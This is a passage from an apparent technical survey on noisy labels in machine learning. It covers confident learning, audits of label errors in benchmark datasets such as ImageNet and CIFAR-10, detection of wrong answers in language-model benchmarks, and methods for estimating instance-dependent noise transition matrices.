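| **Estimated true cat** | 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.167 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| **Estimated true dog** | 1 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The estimated share of wrong labels is 0.167 + 0.125, or 29 percent. That is 2.33 of the eight photographs, although the count was only two. The extra 0.33 comes from the uncounted photograph, because the scaling assumes that uncounted examples are wrong as often as counted ones with the same label. Nothing in the data supports that assumption, and the uncounted examples are likely to be the ambiguous ones.

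The thresholds protect the counts against a model that favours one class. If the model overstated every cat-probability by 0.1, the thresholds would move to 0.75 and 0.55, and the counts would stay the same.

### Choosing which labels to remove

Northcutt and colleagues compare five rules for finding wrong labels. The simplest ignores the thresholds and flags every example whose most probable class differs from its label. The default rule flags examples that the confident joint counts under a class other than their label.

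The remaining rules use the joint distribution only to decide how many examples to remove, and choose which ones by ranking. "Prune by class" removes the estimated number of errors from each labelled group, starting with the lowest self-confidence. "Prune by noise rate" works through each pair of classes separately. If the joint distribution implies that 50 photographs labelled "cat" are dogs, this rule removes the 50 whose dog-probability exceeds their cat-probability by the most. The last rule removes only examples that both of these would remove.

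In the worked case, all five rules pick the same two photographs if 1.33 errors is rounded down to one. To check the labels by hand, a reviewer can sort the photographs by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. The photograph labelled "cat" comes first, at −0.6, followed by the one labelled "dog", at −0.4. For training on the cleaned data, the method gives more weight to classes that lost more examples.

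### When the counts are exact

*Confident Learning* proves that the method can find every label error and no others. The first theorem has two conditions:

- The predicted probabilities are "ideal", which means that for every example of true class j they equal row j of T.
- Each diagonal entry of T is the largest in both its row and its column.

For example, the second volunteer's T has the rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). With equal numbers of cats and dogs and ideal predictions, the predicted probability of "cat" is 0.8 for every cat and 0.3 for every dog. The thresholds are 0.66 for cats and 0.59 for dogs. Every cat clears only the cat threshold and every dog clears only the dog threshold, so the method counts every photograph under its true class.

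Further results relax the first condition. They allow the model to scale or shift all its probabilities for a class by constants, or to make a separate error on every example, as long as no error moves a probability across its threshold. They also require that there are no collisions and that each diagonal entry of T is the largest in its column. The selective estimator needs this last condition too.

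The ideal condition requires every example to belong to one class with probability one, because by the central equation only such an example can have noisy probabilities equal to a row of an invertible T. The theorem therefore needs every example to be an anchor point, whereas the anchor-point estimators need only one per class. Under this condition no photograph is ambiguous, and the model's probabilities in effect already identify every true class. The relaxed versions allow errors in those probabilities but still measure the errors from the same ideal values.

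Suppose instead that the photographs come in two kinds. Of 100 cat-like photographs, 90 are of cats and 10 are of dogs. Of 100 dog-like ones, 90 are of dogs and 10 are of cats. The second volunteer labels them all, and the model correctly predicts the probability of a "cat" label, which is 0.75 for the cat-like photographs and 0.35 for the dog-like ones. The thresholds are then 0.62 for cat and 0.54 for dog, so confident learning counts every cat-like photograph as a cat and every dog-like one as a dog.

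| | Flagged | Flagged although correct | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 cat-like photographs** | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| **100 dog-like photographs** | 35 | 8 | 2 |

A quarter of the flagged labels are therefore correct, and all of these belong to animals that look like the other species. The estimated T has the rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.35, 0.65), the same wrong estimate that the anchor estimator produces for this volunteer. These errors occur even with class-conditional noise, unlimited data and a perfect model. Similarly, the top flags in a collection of Amazon reviews included the one-star review "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", which the model classified as positive.

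The opposite failure occurs when the model learns the labellers' mistakes. Suppose the volunteer labels 90 of 100 hairless cats "dog". The model then learns to give hairless cats a dog-probability of about 0.9. If that exceeds the dog threshold, the method counts the 90 wrong labels as correct and may flag the 10 correct ones. Holding out part of the data does not help, because the same mistake is in every part. This noise is instance-dependent, which violates the method's assumption, but nothing in the output shows this.

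### Artificial errors in CIFAR-10

To test confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues randomly flipped 20, 40 or 70 percent of the training labels in CIFAR-10, with probabilities that depended on each image's true class. They also varied how many pairs of classes could be confused, from all of them to 40 percent.

At 20 and 40 percent noise, the estimated joint distribution had a root-mean-square error of 0.004 per entry. If 40 percent noise were spread evenly over all pairs of classes, each pair's true entry would be 0.0044, and an estimate of "no noise" would have an error of about 0.013. The estimate was therefore informative about the total amount of noise and the most common confusions, but much less so about rare ones.

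At 20 percent noise, the default rule found 86 to 88 percent of the wrong labels, and 67 to 70 percent of the labels it flagged were in fact wrong. With 10,000 wrong labels among 50,000 images, that means it found roughly 8,600 errors and also flagged roughly 4,200 correct labels. At 40 percent noise, the share of flagged labels that were wrong rose to 77 to 78 percent, partly because there were more errors to find. As in the tests of the anchor-point estimators, the noise was generated to fit the method's assumption.

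Removing the flagged images improved training. At 40 percent noise over all pairs of classes, a network trained on all the images reached 60.2 percent accuracy on clean test images, while one trained after cleaning with the default rule reached 86.7 percent. Cleaning with the simplest rule, which has no thresholds, gave 83.9 percent, so most of the gain came from discarding images whose labels differed from the model's predictions, not from the thresholds. At 70 percent noise, no method got above 42 percent.

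The method was also applied to the training images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, with no noise added. The largest off-diagonal entry was 645 images labelled "projectile" that the method counted as "missile". Another large entry came from "maillot", a class that appears in the dataset twice. When people checked 500 flagged images, they found problems with 58 percent, including images with several objects and overlapping class definitions. An estimated error rate can therefore reflect how a dataset defines its classes as much as mistakes by its labellers.

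### An audit of ten test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to look for naturally occurring errors in ten widely used datasets. They estimated the share of wrong labels in each dataset, flagged that share of the examples, and had workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk review the flagged examples. For two very large datasets, the workers reviewed only a random sample.

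Five workers independently judged each flagged example. They could choose the given label, the label the model predicted, both or neither, and the interface showed typical examples of both classes. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers said it applied.

| Dataset | Contents | Flagged (% of dataset) | Reviewed flags confirmed (%) | Estimated errors (% of dataset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
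| MNIST | handwritten digits | 1.0 | 15 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | photographs | 2.8 | 20 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | photographs | 22.4 | 26 | 5.85 |
| Caltech-256 | photographs | 7.9 | 19 | 1.54 |
| ImageNet | photographs | 10.9 | 54 | 5.83 |
| QuickDraw | sketches | 13.5 | 75 | 10.12 |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.2 | 88 | 1.09 |
| IMDB | film reviews | 5.2 | 55 | 2.90 |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 5.3 | 73 | 3.90 |
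| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.5 | 90 | 1.35 |

On average, reviewers confirmed 51 percent of the flags, and the confirmed errors made up 3.3 percent of a dataset. The share of flags confirmed varied sixfold between datasets, so a count of flags is hard to interpret until someone has checked a sample of them.

"Confirmed" also covers cases where the right label remained unclear. In ImageNet, a majority of workers chose the model's label alone for 1,428 of the 2,916 confirmed errors. In the film reviews, no answer won a majority for 552 of the 725 confirmed errors. The options shown to workers could also mislead them. For an image labelled "tick", they accepted the model's suggestion of "scorpion", but the animal was a camel spider, which is neither.

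The audit reports its error rates as lower bounds because the workers never saw unflagged examples. In a separate review of ImageNet, experts checked one flagged image from each class that had any, and one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes. They spent about 67 seconds on each image, compared with the workers' 5, and found errors in 41 percent of the flagged images and 16 percent of the unflagged ones.

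The unflagged images make up 89 percent of the set, so Northcutt and colleagues conclude that the true error rate is closer to 20 percent than to 6. Confident learning therefore flagged only about three in ten of the errors. More than half of the errors it missed were images that fit both labels, and 3.2 percent of unflagged images had a single clearly better label.

The audit also offers evidence that models learn systematic errors. It ranked 34 ImageNet models on the 1,428 images with a clear correction. The large model NASNet ranked first on the original, wrong labels but 29th on the corrected ones, while the small model ResNet-18 moved from last to first. NASNet reproduced the wrong label on 19.6 percent of these images, compared with 6.5 percent for ResNet-18. The cause may be errors in the training data or years of tuning models to the test set, which the audit does not separate. Selection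 may also contribute, because a model closely related to ResNet-18 proposed the corrections. Still, if better models reproduce more label errors, using a better model in step 1 will not necessarily find more of them.

### Flagged errors and human uncertainty

Another way to check the flags on CIFAR-10 is to compare them with CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how many people chose each label for each of the 10,000 test images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) compares these votes with the output of confident learning. It scores each image by adding the share of people who rejected its official label to the largest share who chose any single other label. The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one.

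More than 30 percent of the flagged images had a score of 0. When Zhang and Evans varied the number of flags and counted a flag as correct if the image scored above 0.5, fewer than a quarter were correct at any setting. The audit's reviewers confirmed a similar share, 20 percent, for the same dataset. The comparison is limited because people can agree on a wrong label, but that seems an unlikely explanation for most everyday photographs of animals and vehicles. It is more likely that these images were difficult for the model but not for people.

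### Later tests of label-error detectors

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) measured missed errors directly, because its reviewers had examined all 40,000 pages in the test set of a document collection. They found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8 percent of the pages. Confident learning estimated 2.0 to 6.0 percent, depending on the model. With the default settings of cleanlab, the standard software package, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Flagging every page whose predicted category differed from its label found 23.5 to 38.4 percent of the wrong labels, and 38 to 53 percent of those flags were correct.

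The estimate for the documents was two to six times too low, whereas the CIFAR-10 audit flagged five times as many labels as its reviewers confirmed. Without a review, it is hard to predict whether an estimate will be too high or too low. The models may have learned recurrent labeling mistakes, which would explain the low estimate for the documents, though other causes are possible.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) proposes a "label-swap audit" that examines a model after its normal training. When errors were concentrated in certain pairs of classes, the audit separated wrong labels from right ones better than confident learning in every run. It took 14 seconds for 5,000 examples, while confident learning needed about 23 minutes to train four extra models.

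However, methods that work on artificial errors may not work on real ones. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) tested label-error detectors on real mistakes in images where annotators had drawn boxes around objects. All of them performed poorly, unlike in earlier tests on artificial errors. A naive method found nearly every mistake, but only 0.4 to 2 percent of its flags were correct.

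Large language models can also detect label errors. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used them to relabel existing text datasets and estimated that 6 to 21 percent of the original labels were wrong. When a model disagreed with a human label at more than 95 percent confidence, the label was wrong in over two-thirds of cases.

#### Errors in language-model benchmarks

The recorded answers to the questions in a language model benchmark can be wrong too. Evidence of these errors usually comes from the responses of many models, so finding them doesn't require training a classifier on the labels. The basic idea is that stronger models should match a correct answer more often than weaker ones.

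Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume each benchmark measures a single ability. Models that get one question right should then tend to get the others right, so a question whose results correlate weakly or negatively with the rest is suspect. They picked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and had reviewers, mostly subject experts, examine them.

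In the best case, 84 percent of the 50 flagged questions had a real flaw. These flaws include ambiguous questions and faulty automatic grading, such as a grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so the figure is not a rate of wrong labels. The review of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also found 16 flawed questions that an earlier systematic revision had missed. Scoring that treated the earlier revision as ground truth would have counted those 16 flags as false alarms.

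A smaller test gave weaker results. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its flags with expert labels for 373 questions from the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, nine of which the experts considered flawed. The best combination of signals flagged 11 questions, including four of the nine. Its flags were correct 15 times as often as random picks would be, but it missed the other five flawed questions, and nine cases are too few for a precise estimate.

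The largest recent test covers seven benchmarks, some with factual questions and others in which the task is to pick the better of several chatbot answers. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected responses from 114 models to about 21,000 items. Item response theory comes from the design of school and aptitude tests. In their version, the probability that a model of ability θ matches the recorded answer is

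P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The probability starts near c for weak models and approaches d for strong ones. The method fits the curve to each item twice, once with d = 1, where strong models match the recorded answer, and once with d = 0, where they don't. It flags the item if the second curve fits better.

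This flagged 874 items, of which 81 percent were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious, leaving aside those without a single best answer, 95 percent were mislabelled. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the recorded answer did almost as well, at 91.5 percent.

However, a language model, GPT-5.4, produced the reference labels behind these percentages by comparing arguments that other strong models had written for and against each recorded answer. Both the detector and the reference labels therefore depend on the outputs of strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but as Land and Bikel acknowledge, that does not rule out errors that all the models share.

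This method can fail in both of the ways that confident learning does. It flagged six of 165 expert-written science questions whose answers two other experts had each reached independently. On such questions, weak models seem to guess and strong ones seem to converge on a tempting wrong answer. The responses alone are not enough to distinguish this pattern from a wrong label.

The method would also count wrong labels as correct if most of the strong models had learned them. One model trained to score chatbot answers agreed with 78 percent of the flagged labels on the chatbot-answer benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38 percent. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmarks.

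## Noise that varies from example to example

Human labellers probably make more mistakes on blurred or unusual photographs than on clear ones, so the noise matrix T(x) changes with x. Under class-conditional noise, an assumption such as the existence of anchor points can narrow the possible matrices down to one. But if every photograph may have its own matrix, the labels are consistent with any set of true classes.

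### Any clean posterior fits the labels

With one label per example, we can learn only how common each kind of example is and its noisy posterior q(x), even from unlimited data. A clean posterior p(x) and a matrix T(x) explain the data if they satisfy the central equation, q(x) = T(x)ᵀp(x), at every x. We can always explain the data by assuming that nobody makes mistakes, in which case T(x) is the identity matrix and p(x) equals q(x).

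A construction in an appendix to the 2024 paper *Label Noise* by Zhu and colleagues goes further. It takes any clean posterior p(x) and sets every row of T(x) equal to the noisy posterior q(x). The probability of noisy label j is then the sum of pᵢ(x) × qⱼ(x) over all classes i, which is qⱼ(x) because the probabilities pᵢ(x) sum to one. Every clean posterior is therefore consistent with every noisy posterior. This matrix describes a labeller who ignores the true class. That is far-fetched for a whole dataset, but the same ambiguity can affect a small part of one.

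Suppose 1 percent of the photographs show hairless animals, and 90 percent of these are labeled "dog". The animals could all be dogs, with the volunteer mislabeling 10 percent of them, or all cats, with the volunteer mislabeling 90 percent. If the two explanations are the same for all other photographs, every possible dataset has the same probability under both, so no test or estimator that uses only these data can distinguish them. More data of the same kind would not help, but trusted labels for a few of the hairless animals would show which explanation is correct.

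### How much error is unavoidable

Someone who only wants an accurate classifier may not need to know T(x). Zhu and colleagues worked out how much the ambiguity costs such a person. They measure the cost as excess error, the amount by which a classifier's true error rate exceeds that of the best possible classifier. It depends on the relative signal strength at each x:

M(x) = min over j of [maxᵢ qᵢ(x) − qⱼ(x)] / [maxᵢ pᵢ(x) − pⱼ(x)]

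The ratio for each class j divides the lead of the most common noisy label over label j by the lead of the most probable true class over class j. The signal strength is the smallest of these ratios, with 0/0 counted as infinite.

In one of their examples there are three classes, the second is certainly the true class, and the noisy probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The ratio is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3 for the first class, (0.6 − 0.1)/1 = 0.5 for the third, and 0/0, counted as infinite, for the second. The signal strength is the smallest of these, 0.3. The most common label is correct, but its lead is much smaller than the true class's. If the noisy probabilities were (0, 0, 1), the ratio for the third class would be 0/1, and the signal strength would be zero. It is also zero wherever else the most common label is not the most probable true class.

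With two classes, the signal strength is (q − ½)/(p − ½), or zero if that ratio is negative. Uniform noise at rate e gives a signal strength of 1 − 2e for every example. For the hairless animals, it is 0.8 if they are dogs and 0 if they are cats. Since the noisy labels fit both possibilities, nobody can calculate the signal strength from them alone.

The main theorem covers all problems in which the signal strength exceeds κ on at least a share 1 − ε of the examples. For any learning method, the expected excess error in the worst of these problems is at least

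(K − 1)/K × ε + c/(κ√n)

Here n is the number of labelled examples and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. To prove this, Zhu and colleagues construct a region that contains a share ε of the examples, where every noisy label is class 1. They draw the region's true class at random from the K classes. The noisy labels are the same whichever class is drawn, so any prediction for the region is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. If ε is 5 percent, the unavoidable excess error is 2.5 percentage points with two classes and 4.5 with ten.

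### Why ignoring the noise is nearly optimal

Zhu and colleagues also analysed the simplest method, which picks the classifier that disagrees least often with the noisy labels. Its expected excess error is at most ε plus a term that shrinks roughly like √(V/n)/κ, where V measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The proof assumes that the family contains the best predictor of the noisy labels. Ignoring the terms that shrink with more data, the upper bound is ε and the lower bound is (K − 1)/K × ε. They differ because a learner who knew where the signal was zero could guess at random there.

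Where the signal strength is positive, the most common label is correct, so ordinary training leads towards the right answer. Where it is zero, correcting the labels cannot improve a worst-case guarantee. Changing "dog" to "cat" for the hairless animals removes errors if they are cats but creates errors if they are dogs, and the guarantee must hold in both cases.

Correction can still be useful in typical cases. In the earlier example, where the volunteer mislabels 40 percent of cats and no dogs, a learner that knows T avoids errors it would make by ignoring the noise. The theorem compares methods across a class of problems that includes very unfavourable ones, and a correct assumption about the noise can exclude those.

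Zhu and colleagues estimated the size of the region without signal in CIFAR-10N, a set of CIFAR-10 images labeled by human annotators. In its noisiest version, 40 percent of the labels are wrong. The researchers trained one classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, then compared the predicted probabilities. From this they conjectured that the signal strength is zero for at most 4 percent of the images. Most of the errors therefore seem to be scattered among images whose most common label is still the right one. However, the estimate required clean labels, and ten everyday categories are a fairly easy case.

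The theory also assumes a classifier of limited flexibility. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks trained directly on noisy labels tend to memorise them. In their experiments, they fitted only a linear classifier to the noisy labels, using fixed image features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, this reached 95.7 percent accuracy, against 96.3 percent for the best of four specialised methods. On CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes, it reached 83.2 percent against 73.8 percent. Much of that lead probably comes from the features, so it is weak evidence that ignoring noise is better than correcting it.

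### When the noisy majority is right

A learner can still find a good classifier in one important case where T(x) varies in an unknown way. Suppose every photograph clearly shows either a cat or a dog, and the volunteer's error rate is below one half for each photograph. The correct label is then more likely than the wrong one at every x, so with enough data, a learner can find the right class everywhere by predicting the more common label.

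In this case the labels also determine each photograph's error rate. If q(x) is 0.7 for "cat", the photograph shows a cat and the volunteer mislabels it 30 percent of the time. The other row of T(x), which gives the error rate if the same photograph showed a dog, remains unknown, but it describes a case that doesn't occur.

With more than two classes, Zhu and colleagues prove that when the true class is certain at every x, the most common label is correct everywhere exactly when each diagonal entry of T(x) is the largest in its row. If the true class is uncertain, this condition doesn't guarantee that the most common label matches the most likely class. Suppose a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.45 and a dog otherwise, and the volunteer never mislabels cats but labels 40 percent of dogs "cat". The probability of the label "cat" is then 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67, even though the photograph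 is more likely to show a dog. The usual definition of bounded noise avoids this problem because it requires the flip rate at each x to be the same for both classes.

If no flip rate exceeds a bound η, the signal strength is at least 1 − 2η everywhere, so no region lacks signal and there is no permanent excess error. With η = 0.4, the signal strength can be as low as 0.2, which makes the remaining error term five times as large as without noise. These results concern the number of examples, not computing time, and finding the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels can be intractable.

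One cannot confirm from the labels that the noise is bounded. For any q(x), one can treat the more common label as correct and every other label as an error, which gives a flip rate of at most one half. Under this reading, the hairless animals are dogs whose labels have a 10 percent error rate. The data are equally consistent with the animals being cats whose labels have a 90 percent error rate, which violates the bound.

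Labels can contradict a stricter assumption, for example that the class is certain and the flip rate is at most 40 percent. If 45 percent of a group of near-identical photographs have the less common label, at least one of those claims is false. But the bound could still hold if the photographs are ambiguous and the volunteer made no mistakes. The tests for bounded noise described later have the same limitation.

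### Noise made of parts or groups

To recover T(x) itself, researchers have added assumptions about how it varies or about what else is known. An assumption cannot identify the noise on its own if it allows T(x) to be the identity matrix everywhere, which would mean that nobody makes mistakes.

In 2020 Xiaobo Xia and several co-authors proposed part-dependent noise. The idea is that an image consists of parts, each with its own labelling difficulty. T(x) is a weighted average of a fixed number of matrices:

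T(x) = ω₁(x)T₁ + … + ω_p(x)T_p

According to *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the user chooses the number of parts, p, and a factorisation of the image features supplies the weights. Only the p matrices, one for each part, remain to be estimated. With ten classes and ten parts, that means estimating 900 numbers for the whole dataset instead of 90 for every image.

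However, if every Tᵢ is the identity matrix, T(x) is too, whatever the weights. The mixture form therefore cannot identify the noise without a further condition, such as anchor points. Cheng and colleagues warn that if the true noise does not have this form, the estimate can be far off even with plenty of data.

Liu and colleagues prove that T can be identified in a related case, where the examples fall into groups and each group has its own T. They build on the theorem that three independent labels per example can identify T(x), but use features of the example in place of the extra labels. The features must be independent of one another once the true class is known, and no two classes may give the same distribution of any feature. K such features and one noisy label per example are enough if the groups are known, and 2GK − 1 features are enough if there are G hidden groups. With ten classes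 and five groups, this means 10 features for known groups and 99 for hidden ones.

Liu and colleagues apply this to part-dependent noise by counting each distinct list of weights as a group. The result is useful if a few combinations of weights recur across many images. If every image has its own weights, the required number of features grows with the number of images.

The independence condition is also hard to meet. Ear shape and fur length both depend on a cat's breed, so they are related even among cats. An estimator that assumes independence could then mistake a difference between breeds for a difference between true classes. Grouping examples with different error rates also causes errors. If the sharp and blurred cats described earlier, with error rates of 5 and 35 percent, share a single estimate, it must be wrong by at least 15 percentage points for one of the two groups.

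In experiments on CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues compared three sources of features for the same estimator of T. With 40 percent instance-dependent noise, features from a network trained on the noisy labels gave a mean error of 0.084 per entry, about the same as assuming no noise. Features from SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, reduced the error to 0.029. IPIRM, the third source, also learns without labels but aims to separate the features more fully. With 30 percent class-conditional noise, its error was 0.037, against 0.044 for SimCLR and 0.145 for the network trained on noisy labels. These results support the idea that better-separated features help, but they don't show that the features met the theorem's conditions.

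### Confidence scores

In *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020) assume that each label comes with a score r, the probability that the label is correct. With two classes, exact scores for both labels at each x would identify the probability of each true class and how often each class is labelled correctly. Suppose 70 percent of a group of similar photographs are labelled "cat", with a score of 0.9, and the rest are labelled "dog", with a score of 0.8. A photograph in this group then shows a cat with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Cats get the correct label with probability 0.63/0.69, or 91 percent, and dogs with probability 0.24/0.31, or 77 percent.

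With more classes, a score gives the probability of an error but not the class that the example really belongs to. Berthon and colleagues therefore add two more ingredients. One is a set of anchor points. The other is the assumption that, once a labeller has made a mistake, the choice among the wrong classes depends only on the true class. Blur might make annotators confuse two bird species more often, for example, but it would not change which species they confuse. The entries of T(x) are then

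Tᵢᵢ(x) = r(x) × qᵢ(x)/pᵢ(x) and Tᵢⱼ(x) = αᵢⱼ × (1 − Tᵢᵢ(x))

where αᵢⱼ is the share of mistakes on class i that result in label j. Because pᵢ(x) is unknown, the algorithm substitutes the current classifier's prediction and updates it after each pass through the data. Each score concerns only the label that was given, so the algorithm uses averages for the diagonal entries of the other classes. A table in the paper lists the transition matrix as identifiable, but the paper gives no theorem for the full procedure.

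The method depends on accurate scores. If the volunteer is completely confident about every label, all scores are 1, and the formulas for two classes give an identity matrix, which means no noise. The method would therefore miss confident mistakes about hairless cats. Berthon and colleagues added random errors to the scores in an artificial dataset, and accuracy remained good. But those errors averaged zero before the scores were cut off at 0 and 1, so the test did not cover systematic overconfidence.

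Good scores may also require trusted labels. For Clothing1M, the collection of a million clothing photographs, Berthon and colleagues obtained the scores from a classifier trained and calibrated on clean labels.

### Transitions from the most probable class

*Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the true label with the Bayes-optimal label, which is the most probable true class given x. It then estimates a matrix T*(x), which gives the probability of each noisy label given the Bayes-optimal label. This helps because some Bayes-optimal labels can be inferred from noisy data if one knows an upper bound ρ on the probability that an example outside class y gets the label y.

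The selection rule, from earlier work by Jiacheng Cheng and co-authors, accepts class y as the Bayes-optimal label if q_y(x) is greater than (1 + ρ)/2. Examples in class y get the label y with probability at most 1, and other examples get it with probability at most ρ, so q_y ≤ p_y + ρ(1 − p_y). If p_y were one half or less, q_y could not exceed (1 + ρ)/2. So when q_y does exceed it, p_y must be greater than one half, which makes y more likely than all the other classes together.

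A neural network then learns T*(x) from the selected examples and predicts it for the rest, but the guarantee covers only the selection. Yang and colleagues describe estimating either kind of matrix from noisy data alone as ill-posed, but they expect the network to generalise if the other examples share the patterns that cause errors. However, one label clearly dominates on each selected example, so the network learns little directly about difficult examples.

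T*(x) also means something different from T(x). For a selected example, the relevant row of T*(x) is q(x). If 70 percent of the labels are "cat", that row is (0.7, 0.3) whether the photograph clearly shows a cat and 30 percent of its labels are wrong, or the photograph is ambiguous and its labels contain no errors. T*(x) is enough to train a classifier that predicts the most probable class, but it does not separate mistakes from ambiguity.

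If the assumed bound is too low, the selected labels can be wrong. In experiments with artificial noise, Yang and colleagues generated errors with an upper bound of 0.6 but set ρ to 0.3 in the selection rule to avoid laborious tuning. The rule therefore used a threshold of 0.65 instead of the 0.8 that a bound of 0.6 requires. It would select an example with q_y = 0.7, even though under a bound of 0.6 the true probability of class y could be as low as 0.25. The method worked well in these experiments, but its guarantee did not cover all the examples it selected.

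### Smoothness between neighbours

Cheng and colleagues assume that similar examples have similar transition matrices. Their method takes the noisy labels, a set of examples selected by the rule above, and a measure of distance between the examples' features. It trains a classifier together with a network that estimates T(x), and penalises differences between the matrices of close neighbours that have the same noisy label.

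They argue that smoothness should make T(x) unique given unlimited data, but they do not prove it. Smoothness alone does not make T(x) unique, because the identity matrix at every x is perfectly smooth and always fits the data. Any additional information must come from the selected examples or the other parts of the training procedure.

One of those parts is hard to reconcile with the assumption, because it rewards different matrices for close neighbours that have different noisy labels. T(x) describes probabilities, so two neighbours with the same matrix can easily get different labels by chance. If each has a 70 percent probability of the label "cat", their labels differ 42 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues justify the reward by noting that each noisy label comes from only one row of T(x).

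Smoothness is plausible for blur or poor lighting, which affect similar images in similar ways. It can fail when a small detail determines whether people recognise an object. Two photographs of a bird may be almost identical except that only one shows the tail marking that distinguishes its species. The method would then pull their very different error rates towards each other.

Cheng and colleagues measured the error of their estimated T(x) on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise, but only for the row that had produced each label. The error fell during training and was smaller at lower noise rates. This shows that the method can recover useful information about that kind of noise, but it does not prove identification.

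### Causal structure

In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) use information in the examples themselves. They assume the true label is a cause of the features. In a photograph of a house number, for instance, the number determines which digits are on the plate, and lighting and camera angle then affect the image. If the label does affect the features in this way, images of the same class may form a cluster that a model can find without labels.

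Their method trains a model to reconstruct each image from its class and a short list of other factors. It uses the noisy labels that look most reliable to match clusters to classes. In a demonstration with two crescent-shaped classes and 45 percent noise, requiring each class to lie along a curve let the method recover the true classes.

Unlike smoothness, a strict enough assumption about the shape of each class can rule out the explanation that all the labels are correct. If the hairless animals clearly belong to the cluster of cats, their "dog" labels are probably mistakes. But this only works if the clusters match the classes. If the images separate more clearly into indoor and outdoor scenes than into cats and dogs, the method could treat correct labels as errors. Yao and colleagues leave a proof of identifiability to future work. They take the method's high accuracy as evidence that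 the label causes the features in their datasets, but the accuracy could have other causes.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, divide the features into a part that determines the true label and a part that influences labelling errors. They prove that the distribution of noisy labels that would result from setting the true label by intervention is identifiable if one can recover the part that influences errors. In the proof, the distribution reduces to the probability of each noisy label given the true label and the part that influences errors.

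That probability still involves the true label, which is unobserved. Li, Chang and colleagues therefore treat the true label as partly observed, by accepting the labels of examples that a network fits easily. The theorem does not show that those labels are correct. If the network has learned to classify hairless cats as dogs, it will easily fit hairless cats labeled "dog", and the method will accept those wrong labels.

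Selecting easy examples can also distort the data. Berthon and colleagues showed this with three classes arranged in circles, where labels near the top were much noisier than labels near the bottom. After ten passes through the data, a network that kept the half of the examples with the smallest losses had mostly selected examples from the cleaner region, so it had little information about the noisier region, where correction mattered most.

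### What the benchmark results show

Most of the evidence for these methods is classification accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 with 50 percent artificial instance-dependent noise, as reported in three of the papers. "Single T" is forward correction with one matrix for all examples.

| Method | Yang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
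| No correction | 51.5 | 58.9 | 39.4 |
| Single T | 52.3 | 65.9 | 46.3 |
| Part-dependent | 56.6 | 64.6 | – |
| Bayes-optimal labels | 59.2 | 63.3 | – |
| Smoothness | – | 73.8 | – |
| Causal structure | – | – | 77.4 |

Results from training without correction differ by almost 20 percentage points between papers, so numbers from different columns are not comparable. The ranking of the methods also changes between papers. Yang and colleagues found that their method outperformed the part-dependent noise method, while Cheng and colleagues found the reverse. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a single T did better than either method, even though the noise varied between examples.

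All three papers generated the errors with versions of a method from the work on part-dependent noise. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, the method draws a random vector for each class, projects the image features onto these vectors, and combines the result with the true class to produce a noisy label. Similar images therefore tend to have similar error probabilities, as the smoothness assumption requires, but human mistakes may not follow this pattern.

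Higher accuracy can indicate a better estimate of T. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* found that under uniform noise, volume minimisation usually classified more accurately when its estimate of T was closer to the truth. But on Clothing1M, where the errors are real and the true T(x) is unknown, accuracy gives no reason to prefer one assumption over another. The methods based on confidence scores, Bayes-optimal labels and smoothness each reached about 73.3 percent, though the confidence-score method also used clean labels. DivideMix, which does not estimate T(x), reached 74.7 percent in the comparison by Cheng and colleagues.

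## Using several labels per example to recover error rates

When several people label the same photograph, their pattern of agreement gives information about their error rates that a single label cannot. If their mistakes are independent, three labels per photograph are often enough to recover each person's transition matrix without knowing which animals the photographs show.

### Treating the true label as a hidden class

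Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate the error rates of individual observers who compile patient records when the patient's true answer is unknown. In their model, each example has a hidden true label, and each labeller has their own transition matrix. The model makes two assumptions about errors:

- A labeller's matrix is the same for every example, so each person's noise is class-conditional.
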